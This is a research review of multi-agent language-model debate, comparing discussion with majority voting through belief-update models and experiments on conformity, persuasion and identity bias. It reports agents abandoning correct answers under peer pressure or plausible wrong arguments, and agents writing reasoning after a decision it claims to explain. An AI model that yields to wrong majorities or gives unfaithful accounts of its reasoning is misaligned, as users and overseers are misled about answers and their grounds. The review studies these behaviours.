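Kwak, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, used much stronger models. Their system, which won a 2026 physics competition, combined GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On 200 college physics questions in text form, a single model scored 72.0%. A majority vote among the three models raised this to 79.5%, and further rounds of debate added no net correct answers.

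However, this system left little room for discussion. If two of the three models agreed in the first round, it accepted their answer, so it never reopened a wrong majority. When all three disagreed, they tried again after reading only the earlier solutions that a checking model had approved. The result is good evidence for pooling different models' answers, but it can't show whether discussion would have corrected a shared mistake.

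Some comparisons give voting and discussion the same computing budget. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time, the best vote 68.7% and the best discussion 70.0%. Adding agents helped up to a total of four, but adding rounds did not help.

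*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds before the final vote. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports only a slight average lead for discussion when compute is equal, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

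The strongest evidence against this view comes from *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026). It covers 6,925 discussions of MMLU-Pro questions by groups of three copies of the same model, using 14 different models. Discussion changed the group's first majority answer from wrong to right in 804 cases and from right to wrong in 251. This was a net gain of 553 right answers, or 8 percentage points.

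Part of that gain comes from comparing discussion with a very small vote. Three agents often give three different answers, and the researchers' program then picks whichever comes first alphabetically. About 10% of the majority counts in a subset of the data needed this rule. Discussion can settle such ties sensibly, but so could a vote with more answers. The discussions produced twelve answers for every three in the vote, so the 8 points probably overstate discussion's advantage over a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

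The results also varied widely between models. Discussion overturned none of DeepSeek's correct majorities, 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 8.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The average for the six Qwen models was 25%. Accuracy can change little even when discussion reverses many majorities. Three GLM-4.6 agents started with 152 of 200 questions right and ended with 151, because discussion overturned six correct majorities and corrected five wrong ones.

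### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues model an agent that only counts the other agents' answers during a discussion. Its belief is a list of positive weights, one for each possible answer, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's weight divided by the total. An agent with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. Weights of 30 and 20 give the same probability but represent a firmer belief, which new answers change less.

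The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. To answer, the agent draws one set of probabilities from it and then uses them to draw an answer. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent with weights of 3 and 2 reads answers from three peers, each also right 60% of the time. Its total weight rises from 5 to 8, and its new belief depends on how many peers happen to be right.

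| Peers who are right | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

On average, 1.8 peers are right, so the expected new belief is

(3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. The same holds for any starting belief. If the agent has total weight A and believes in the right answer with probability p, that answer has weight pA. Reading n peers with the same belief adds np to this weight on average and n to the total, which gives

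(pA + np) / (A + n) = p.

In this model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Discussion therefore doesn't make an agent more likely to be right on average, however many rounds it lasts. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares the process to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour.

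A single discussion can change beliefs even though the average stays constant. The agent in the example ends the round with a belief between 37.5% and 75%, depending on how many of its peers happen to be right. Chance matters most in the early rounds because the total weight keeps growing. If all three peers are right, a belief of 60% rises by 15 points in the first round but by only 6 in the fifth. Discussion would therefore entrench a wrong answer in some groups and the right one in others because of chance in the first round, without changing the average belief.

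### When the theorem applies

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including its own. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition, but an agent that is right 60% of the time does not if its three peers are right only 40% of the time. If it starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, reading its peers' answers lowers its expected belief in the right answer to (3 + 1.2) / 8, or 52.5%. Its peers gain from reading its answers, though, and the group's average belief can stay constant if every agent reads all the others and all have the same total weight.

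The pattern of communication can also violate the condition. If three identical agents sit in a line and read only their neighbours' answers, the middle agent reads more answers than either agent at the ends. After one round their beliefs may differ, and the middle agent's belief may no longer match the average belief of its neighbours.

A more important assumption is that agents give right and wrong answers equal weight. Suppose the agent in the example finds correct reasoning somewhat more convincing, and adds 1.5 for each peer with the right answer but only 1 for each peer with a wrong one. Its expected belief then rises from 60% to 63.5% in one round, and would keep rising. Choi and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because its agents see only how many peers chose each answer. The theorem therefore covers only agents that count answers, and experiments are needed to find out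 whether language model agents also respond to the reasoning behind them.

Other papers identify what could give right answers the extra weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* attributes it to agents' stated confidence, provided they are more confident when right. A more varied set of first answers improves only the starting probability. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) attributes the extra weight to training each agent to judge the discussion for itself. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, in which a correct answer in one round raises the expected accuracy of the next. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether agents can recognise a correct answer.

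Choi and colleagues offer some evidence that their agents did little more than count votes. On most question sets, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level from the first discussion round to the fifth. On formal logic, though, the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49% to 40%.

These measurements also appear to leave out the largest change, which came between the blind round and the first discussion round. A lone Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but the average agent got 54% right after one round of discussion. On school maths, accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. Under a martingale, average accuracy would not change at that step either, so the theorem cannot explain the harm that discussion seems to have done to Qwen's accuracy on maths.

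In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the martingale as a baseline that a group may or may not exceed. In their tests, discussion gave Qwen2.5-3B little gain over voting, as the theorem predicts. With the newer Qwen3-4B, discussion beat voting and kept its lead over several rounds. Using the same amount of computation, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with discussion and 71.6% with a vote of twenty answers, across eight sets of questions. Most of that lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, discussion led by an average of only 0.8 points.

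Zhao and colleagues also divide the gain over a vote into three parts:

gain = HR + NI − VL.

In a hypothetical set of questions, the majority is wrong but at least one agent is right on 12%, every agent is wrong on 18%, and the majority is right on 70%. If discussion corrects 40% of the first group and 5% of the second but spoils 4% of the third, it gains 4.8 + 0.9 − 2.8, or 2.9 percentage points. When agents are nearly always right or wrong together, the first group is small, so even very persuasive agents would have little to recover.

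### What voting does to a shared anchor

Voting removes scattered errors but amplifies common ones. In the earlier example of five people choosing between two answers, a vote raised accuracy from 60% to 68% but lowered it from 40% to 32%. A misleading cue that pulls each of five agents from 60% down to 40% would therefore turn the vote from a help into a harm. In general, if each agent is independently right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

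10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

The three terms cover the cases in which exactly three, four or five agents are right. A fair comparison with two rounds of discussion among five agents is a vote over fifteen answers, which would be right 79% of the time without the cue and 21% with it. Adding answers to a vote therefore makes it less accurate on questions where most agents fall for the same cue.

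Discussion changes these figures slightly even if it only mixes the agents' beliefs. When five agents with weights of 3 and 2 read one another's answers once, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right 66.7% of the time instead of 68.3%. The agents have absorbed the same random errors, so their mistakes cancel out less often. With weights of 2 and 3, as under a shared anchor, the majority improves from 31.7% to 33.3% for the same reason.

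If discussion always made the five agents unanimous without changing their average accuracy, the group would be right as often as a single agent: 60% of the time without the anchor and 40% with it. Such discussion would do slightly better than a vote on anchored questions, but only because voting amplifies the agents' errors on those questions, and the agents would still be as badly misled as they were alone.

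Batra and colleagues measured how quickly discussion makes agents right and wrong together. They convert the correlation ρ between three agents' correctness into an equivalent number of independent voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ). The agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of discussion, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone.

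When two agents had outvoted one in the blind round and the group later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. After three rounds, groups that discussed their answers were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than groups whose agents reconsidered alone. The first vote would often have given the same wrong answer, but with a two-to-one vote the user can at least see that one agent disagreed.

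### How agents could amplify a majority

In Choi and colleagues' model, each peer adds a fixed amount to an answer's weight. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) models peers' influence as multiplicative instead. An agent infers the idea behind a question, called a latent concept, and then writes an answer based on it. When the agent reads other agents' responses, it multiplies the probability of each concept by the probability that the concept would have produced each response.

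Suppose that before reading any responses, an agent considers the right interpretation of a question three times as likely as a wrong one. It reads four responses, each three times as likely under the wrong interpretation. The first makes the odds even, and the other three make them 27 to 1 against the right interpretation. If the agent instead started with weights of 3 and 1 and added 1 to the wrong interpretation's weight for each response, the odds against the right interpretation would be only 5 to 3.

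Using this model, Estornell and Liu prove that a larger group of identical agents is more likely to keep the same leading concept from one round to the next. If enough responses share a concept, that concept alone determines the next answer, regardless of the question. They also prove that the group's expected accuracy at the end of the discussion falls as more agents share a misconception.

When beliefs drift toward the majority's answer, whether it is right or wrong, they no longer follow a martingale, but the group's accuracy can still be the same as a vote's. If every agent moves to the answer that led in the blind round, the verdict matches the vote's, and discussion has added only agreement. The convergence proofs, however, describe what happens as the number of agents or similar responses grows without limit. Real groups often have three to five agents, and a minority may have an argument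 strong enough to outweigh the rest.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours. Agents choose between two options. The group's lean, m, is the share choosing one option minus the share choosing the other, so a 60–40 split has a lean of 0.2. Leaving out random fluctuations, the lean in the next round is

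tanh((λzm + b) / T).

Here λ is an agent's conformity, z is the number of peers it reads, and b is its own preference. T is the temperature, and raising it makes a model's choices more random. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones below 1.

If the agents have no preference of their own, whether an initial majority grows depends on whether λz/T is above 1. At 0.5, a 60–40 split shrinks to about 52–48 after two rounds. At 2, the same split grows to 69–31 after one round and 97–3 after four. In a martingale, it would stay at 60–40 on average. When λz/T is above 1, a slight shared lean toward either the right answer or a wrong one can therefore grow until the group is nearly unanimous.

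Okawa tested the model's predictions on eleven language models, mostly with tasks that have no right answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I or deciding whether Jane or John should do a job. The agents saw one another's choices but no reasons for them. At low temperatures, weak preferences often became nearly unanimous within a few rounds, as predicted. In small groups the change was gradual, without a sharp threshold. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek agents reached a weaker consensus than groups of identical agents.

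The effect also appeared in more realistic tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing investments at a low temperature soon agreed on portfolios that heavily favoured American companies. When six copies of GPT-3.5 judged pairs of answers, they came to favour the answers GPT-3.5 had written, and they agreed with human judges less than they did at higher temperatures.

Not all the fitted values of λ support this explanation. On the task with Jane and John, the GPT models had negative conformity, meaning they tended to move away from their peers' choices. Such agents could never pass the threshold, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents still reached a biased consensus on the same task. Some of their agreement may have come from a shared preference, which would also have decided a vote.

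## Whether agents yield to peers, to arguments or to a second look

When agents that disagreed end up agreeing, their peers' arguments may have persuaded them. The agents may instead have conformed to the majority, whatever its reasons. Or each agent may have moved to an answer it would have reached on a second attempt without any peers. The transcript can look the same in all three cases, because an agent that changes its answer usually writes a reason for doing so.

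Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If agents respond to arguments, designers should show them more of one another's reasoning and help them check it. If agents conform, designers should hide how many peers gave each answer and who those peers were. If a second look is enough to change agents' answers, the peers are unnecessary, and disagreement will disappear even if their votes are hidden. Anyone who wants to know where the agents first disagreed would then have to save their blind-round answers.

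Most experiments on conformity cannot separate the effects of peers, arguments and a second look. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that few of them vary whether an agent's answer is public, as Deutsch and Gerard did with their closed booths. Two studies from 2026 come closer by having agents answer again with no peers, with only the peers' answers, and with the peers' reasoning as well.

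### Seven judges look again

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 short computer programs were correct. The judges included GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Shu checked their verdicts by running each program on a full set of tests. The judges completed a blind round and then three discussion rounds, in which each judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each peer, with the peers unnamed and in random order.

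The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Programs with a unanimous verdict | Individual verdicts that changed | Majority verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| First discussion | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Second discussion | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Third discussion | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

One round of discussion produced almost all the agreement, but it corrected only two wrong majority verdicts and overturned no correct ones. Few judges had to change their verdicts to make the panel unanimous, because all but ten of the 176 programs that split the judges in the blind round had only one or two dissenters. On average, fewer than one judge in seven changed its verdict on a program.

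About 96% of the flips went toward the majority of the judge's peers. This alone doesn't establish conformity, because with only two possible verdicts, any dissenter that changed its verdict had to join the majority. To find out why the dissenters changed their verdicts, Shu repeated the first discussion round with parts of it removed or replaced. The next table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

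| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full discussion's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Blind round, for comparison | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Nothing from peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement appeared even when no judge saw another's verdict. Showing judges their peers' real verdicts raised unanimity by 6 percentage points, and adding reasoning raised it by another 4.3 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). A prompt to take a careful second look was apparently enough to bring most dissenting judges back to the common verdict. Peers may still have influenced those judges in the full discussion, since a judge that would have changed its verdict alone may also respond to peers.

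The random verdicts were meant to test whether judges would follow a majority whose verdicts were unrelated to the program. About 90% of flips went toward the random majority, and Shu concludes that the displayed verdicts steered the judges. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because following the majority was almost the same as changing to "correct", which was also the right verdict for most of the programs. Each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the real ones, so a majority of six such verdicts, leaving out ties, would be "correct" about 99% of the time. A fair test would compare these flips with those of judges that saw no peers, or use random majorities that were equally often "correct" and "incorrect". The random verdicts did have some effect, though, because judges that saw them were less unanimous than judges that saw no peers.

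In at least some cases, judges yielded to the majority. One dissenter correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

The experiment probably understates what arguments can do, because it lost many of the hardest cases. On easy programs, a second look can correct a slip, which leaves little for an argument to settle. A program was dropped from all later rounds if any judge's response was unreadable, and this removed 277 of the 600 programs in the first discussion round. The judges had split four to three in the blind round on 31% of the dropped programs, compared with 4% of the rest. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses. Without it, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55% to 95%, but that analysis also kept only about half of the programs.

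The 400-character excerpts also left little room for an argument, and the judges' responses were limited to 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. The judges ran at temperature zero, so the size of the effect may differ at ordinary temperature settings. Shu found a similar jump, from 74% to 97%, on 141 maths problems, but did not repeat all the controls on them.

### How many flips need peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 exam questions, most with more than two options. The agents disagreed on 1,040 of these in the blind round, and the study used those questions, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then reconsidered its first answer in three separate runs: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

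In 37% of the pairings, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 29% of the rest, the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing it without the reasoning, and Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Another 487 agents kept their answers in both of those runs but adopted a peer's answer once they could read the reasoning.

| When the agent changed | Number | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
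|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone had a better ratio of good to harm than either kind of peer influence. Changes that agents made only after reading the reasoning did slightly more harm than good, but these agents were unusual because they had already resisted two other chances to change.

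The results were similar for the whole group's verdicts. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time in the blind round and 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone. It was also right 77.35% of the time after the agents read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning made 107 verdicts right and another 107 wrong.

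Peers didn't help more partly because they often didn't have the right answer either. Among agents that kept a wrong answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. When at least one peer was right, agents adopted right answers more readily than wrong ones. Adjusted for how many peers backed the agent's own answer, the rates were 33% for wrong agents correcting themselves and 24% for right agents giving up their answer.

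The 29% figure probably includes some flips due to chance. Hao and colleagues checked each agent's stability by having it reconsider alone only once, and some of the agents that passed would probably have changed their answers on another attempt. Even at temperature zero, identical blind-round requests to GPT-4o produced different answers in 22% of comparisons on a set of hard science questions. On the same questions, agents changed 9% of their answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. Across models, the share of answers that changed without peers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Because the rate of second-look flips varies with the wording of the request and the model, researchers can't subtract the same rate from every discussion.

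Hao and colleagues predicted from the blind round which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer, and gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful adoptions in this group fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0. If conformity were mainly harmful, reducing it should have raised accuracy.

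The prompt could help when the researchers used the answer key to choose which agents received it. Among agents that were right and had kept their answer when alone, it raised accuracy by almost 15 points for those most at risk of yielding. A real system has no answer key, so it cannot tell which agents should keep their answers. Hussain and Nielbo met the same obstacle with their five prompts.

### What agents take from an argument

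Reasoning added little agreement in Shu's experiment and did not improve group accuracy in Hao and colleagues' experiment, but Batra and colleagues found that agents do respond to it. They measured how a peer's message changed the odds that an agent would choose the peer's answer over its own. With Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the final answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and seeing the reasoning without the final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7.

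These findings conflict less than they seem to. Reasoning usually reveals its conclusion, so removing the last line doesn't separate the argument from the answer. Shu's comparison measures what reasoning adds after agents know the verdicts, by which point many dissenters had already changed sides. A message can also shift an agent's odds without changing its answer.

Models also yield to bad arguments, which is a bigger problem. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues told models that they had previously given the right answer, then showed them one peer with a wrong answer and varied what the peer wrote in support. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

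| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that the answer was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that solved nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The overall rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the differences within each column are more informative. Text that merely looked like reasoning persuaded GPT-4o more often than a bare claim did, but it persuaded DeepSeek-V4-Flash less often. All three models were most likely to accept the plausible wrong argument, though it was also the longest message, and its length may have contributed. Even if persuasion explains why a group converged, the group may not have converged for good reasons.

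Agents' explanations are unreliable evidence of what changed their minds. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that later changed their answer, 65% already chose the new answer at this point, compared with 22% when agents were reconsidering alone. The gap between reading peers and reconsidering alone was 36 points for Gemma 4 E4B and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the reasoning that agents wrote after reading their peers' messages therefore came after the decision it appeared to explain. The agents may still have weighed the arguments as they read them, so an early decision could reflect persuasion or conformity.

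### What remains after an agent gives way

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may still carry some of the information behind its old one. *Silent Dissent* tested for this with questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. The agent answered alone, and then three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain or Italy.

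The researchers then examined the model's internal activity just before it answered again. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state tends to make the model produce later. They checked how often the original intermediate step was among the top 100 words, and subtracted the rate at which an unrelated place of the same kind appeared there.

| Model | Agents that gave in | Original step detected, above the unrelated one |
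|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 3 points |

In the first three models, agents that had adopted the wrong answer often still represented the step that led to the right one, but Llama's agents barely did. When the researchers hid each agent's own earlier answer from it, however, the step was detectable in all four models, by 25 points in Llama. The models must therefore have been working the step out again from the question, even while giving the majority's answer.

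This doesn't mean that the agents still favored their first answer, because a model can represent Spain just because the question relates to it. Agents that gave in also tended to represent the country or city behind their peers' answer. The researchers tested whether the original step could still affect the answer by artificially strengthening it in agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated step. It had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

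The method covers only a narrow range of questions, because each model's knowledge was good enough for the test on just 3 to 9% of the available facts. It has also not yet improved vote counting. When copies of each model held a real discussion, counting the answers read from the agents' internal states was no more accurate after one round than counting their stated answers. An agent's initial internal answer can also be wrong.

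### A model of agents with hidden preferences

If agents return to an answer they favour, their beliefs should drift in ways their peers' opinions don't explain. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) express this as an equation in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. Their "anchor" is an agent's unstated underlying belief, rather than an early piece of information.

They start from a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed for human groups. Let xᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i gives to an answer in round t. In the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, the agent moves toward its peers but is also pulled back to its own first opinion:

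xᵢ(t+1) = s[xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))] + (1 − s)xᵢ(0).

The sum covers the peers whose answers the agent reads, ε sets how far the agent moves toward them, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how open it is to influence. If s is 1, the agent's first opinion has no lasting pull. Because each new belief is an average of earlier ones, no agent can become more confident in an answer than the most confident agent was at the start.

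The hidden-anchor model replaces the agent's first opinion with an unstated belief, bᵢ:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) − α Σⱼ(xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)) − βᵢ(xᵢ(t) − bᵢ).

Here α measures the pull toward peers and βᵢ measures the pull toward the hidden belief. If bᵢ equals xᵢ(0), this becomes the Friedkin–Johnsen rule again.

Suppose all the agents initially give the right disease a probability of 60%. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, that probability stays at 60%. If instead each agent has a hidden belief of 90% and β is 0.34, it rises to 70% after one round and 86% after five. Pokharel and Dantu saw a similar rise in one discussion among Llama agents, whose probability for COVID, the right diagnosis, went from 60% to 93%.

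The researchers tested the model on ten diagnosis cases, each with 42 possible diseases. They arranged three copies of a language model in a ring, where each copy read one neighbour's answer over five rounds, and ran every case three times. To check that the hidden beliefs weren't just a product of fitting the data, they estimated the beliefs from two runs and used them to predict the changes in the third. In the table, a prediction score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average change, and a negative score is worse than that.

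| Model | Score of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule | Score of the hidden-anchor model | Belief in the right disease left its starting range by over 10 points | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% of runs | 43% of runs |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% | 57% |

The hidden-anchor model clearly improved the predictions only for Llama. For Qwen it made no real difference on average, and for gpt-oss it made the predictions much worse. Llama was also the least accurate of the three, so a strong drift toward a hidden belief is not evidence that the belief is correct.

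Even Llama's result has another possible explanation. Agents may treat a peer's agreement as new evidence, as they do in Estornell and Liu's model. If two agents choosing between two options each give the same option 60%, an agent that treats the other's opinion as independent evidence should move to 69%, which is outside the starting range even without a hidden belief. Pokharel and Dantu did not test agents reconsidering alone, which would help to tell the two explanations apart. An agent on its own should still shift if a hidden belief is pulling it, but not if the shift depends on agreement from peers.

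### The jury that could not agree

Agents changed their answers readily in all these experiments, but not in *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026). Twelve agents played the jurors in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. Of 18 simulated juries, 17 ended without a unanimous verdict. GPT-4o juries averaged about one vote change per run, and juries of Meta's Llama 4 Scout averaged between two and six, depending on the instructions.

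Ersoz concludes that anchoring is the main way such groups fail, but each juror had been given a character with biases, arguments to make and, in two of the three conditions, a starting vote. One juror was described as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", and the lone dissenter as unshakeable. An agent that sticks to such a part is following its instructions, so its persistence is weak evidence of how firmly it would hold an answer of its own.

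The only verdict, an acquittal by a Llama jury, came in the third condition, which removed the starting votes. The characters otherwise stayed the same, so most of the pressure to hold a position probably remained. A single holdout among the twelve jurors produces a hung jury, so the 17 failures don't mean that the jurors were evenly divided or that none of them changed position.

An instruction to keep an open mind raised the average number of vote changes in Llama juries from two to six but made no difference to GPT-4o juries. With three runs per condition, this comparison between the models is only suggestive. Ersoz attributes the difference to heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback in GPT-4o, a form of training that rewards responses people prefer, but acknowledges that the details of GPT-4o's training are secret. The two models also differ in many other respects, so the experiment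 cannot show that training is the cause.

Other evidence suggests that such training makes models more likely to yield. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on human feedback changed their answers more often when people questioned them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Among the components that help the model agree with a user's opinion, the strongest ones in early layers had more than twice as much effect after training, while those in later layers were about as strong as before. Both results concern agreement with people rather than with other agents, but neither supports the claim that this training makes models rigid.

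*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) also simulated a jury and found that early impressions were hard to shift. Its jurors had assigned profiles too, so it is again unclear whether the agents were anchoring or acting out those profiles.

### When agents cling and when they yield

The same model can stick to an answer too firmly or abandon it too easily, depending on what it is shown. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told the model an invented adviser's choice and accuracy, and let it answer again. The model could see its first answer in some trials but not in others.

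When an adviser disagreed with it, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 39% of trials if its first answer was visible and in 85% if it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. The model was not simply copying its earlier answer, because in a separate test it usually fixed the mistake when researchers replaced its correct answer to a very easy question with a wrong one.

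Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The model should now be 56% sure (0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7)) and keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma typically lowered its confidence about two and a half times as much as it should have. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, Gemma changed its answer more often than not unless it had been at least 77% confident. When the adviser agreed, Gemma gave the advice roughly the right weight.

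*Silent Dissent* reports a similar result for groups. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three wrong peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when that answer was hidden. Hiding the answer also raised the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, from 39% to 73%, and for Gemma 4 E4B, from 25% to 36%. Only Llama 3.1 8B gave in less often, with its rate falling from 90% to 71%. Jurors' own earlier speeches may also have contributed to the hung juries, if the jurors could read them as well as their assigned roles.

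Uncertainty can also affect how much models rely on their own evidence. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave models private evidence that exactly cancelled out the evidence from other people's choices. The models mostly followed the private evidence in a medical task with moderate uncertainty, but relied on it significantly less in a more uncertain legal task.

Labels that tell an agent which answer is its own have a separate effect. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, paired each agent with one peer and looked at cases where the two disagreed. They define conformity as the share of these cases in which the agent switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it keeps its own. They then extend the model from *Debate or Vote*, in which an agent adds to an answer's weight each time it reads that answer. In the new version,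 the agent can add more for a peer than for itself:

conformity − obstinacy = [(P − O) + (wₚ − wₒ)] / A.

P and O are the agent's existing weights on the peer's answer and its own, and wₚ and wₒ are the amounts the update adds to them. A is the total weight after the update. P − O reflects the agent's prior belief, and wₚ − wₒ is its identity bias.

Suppose an agent gives its own answer a weight of 3 and its peer's a weight of 2. If it adds 1 to each, it keeps its answer with a probability of 4/7, or 57%. If it instead adds 1 to its own and 3 to its peer's, the weights become 4 and 5, and it switches with a probability of 5/9, or 56%. It now favours the answer it originally believed less, although the peer gave no better argument.

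To measure this bias, Choi and colleagues removed the labels so that agents couldn't tell which of the two answers was their own. They tested five models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels had made agents more likely to choose the peer's answer. On medical exam questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B. On school maths with labels, it kept its own answer in 54% of disagreements and switched in 23%. Without labels, it still favoured its own answer, but less strongly.

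Removing the labels seems to prevent harmful changes of answer more selectively than telling agents to stand firm. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing them reduced the rate at which right agents gave way to wrong peers by 64%, but the rate at which wrong agents accepted corrections by only 15%. By contrast, the independence prompts that Hao and colleagues tested cut helpful adoptions at least as much as harmful ones.

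The direction of the bias is less certain. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's own response and that of a peer who disagreed, without changing the wording of either. All three models gave more weight to whichever text was labelled as their own. The label multiplied the odds in that text's favour by between 2.1 and 3.7. One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, which had favoured its peer on all four question sets in Choi and colleagues' tests. Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference before it wrote any reasoning, whereas Choi and colleagues used its finished answer, and the prompts also differed. Either difference might explain the reversal, but nobody has tested them together.

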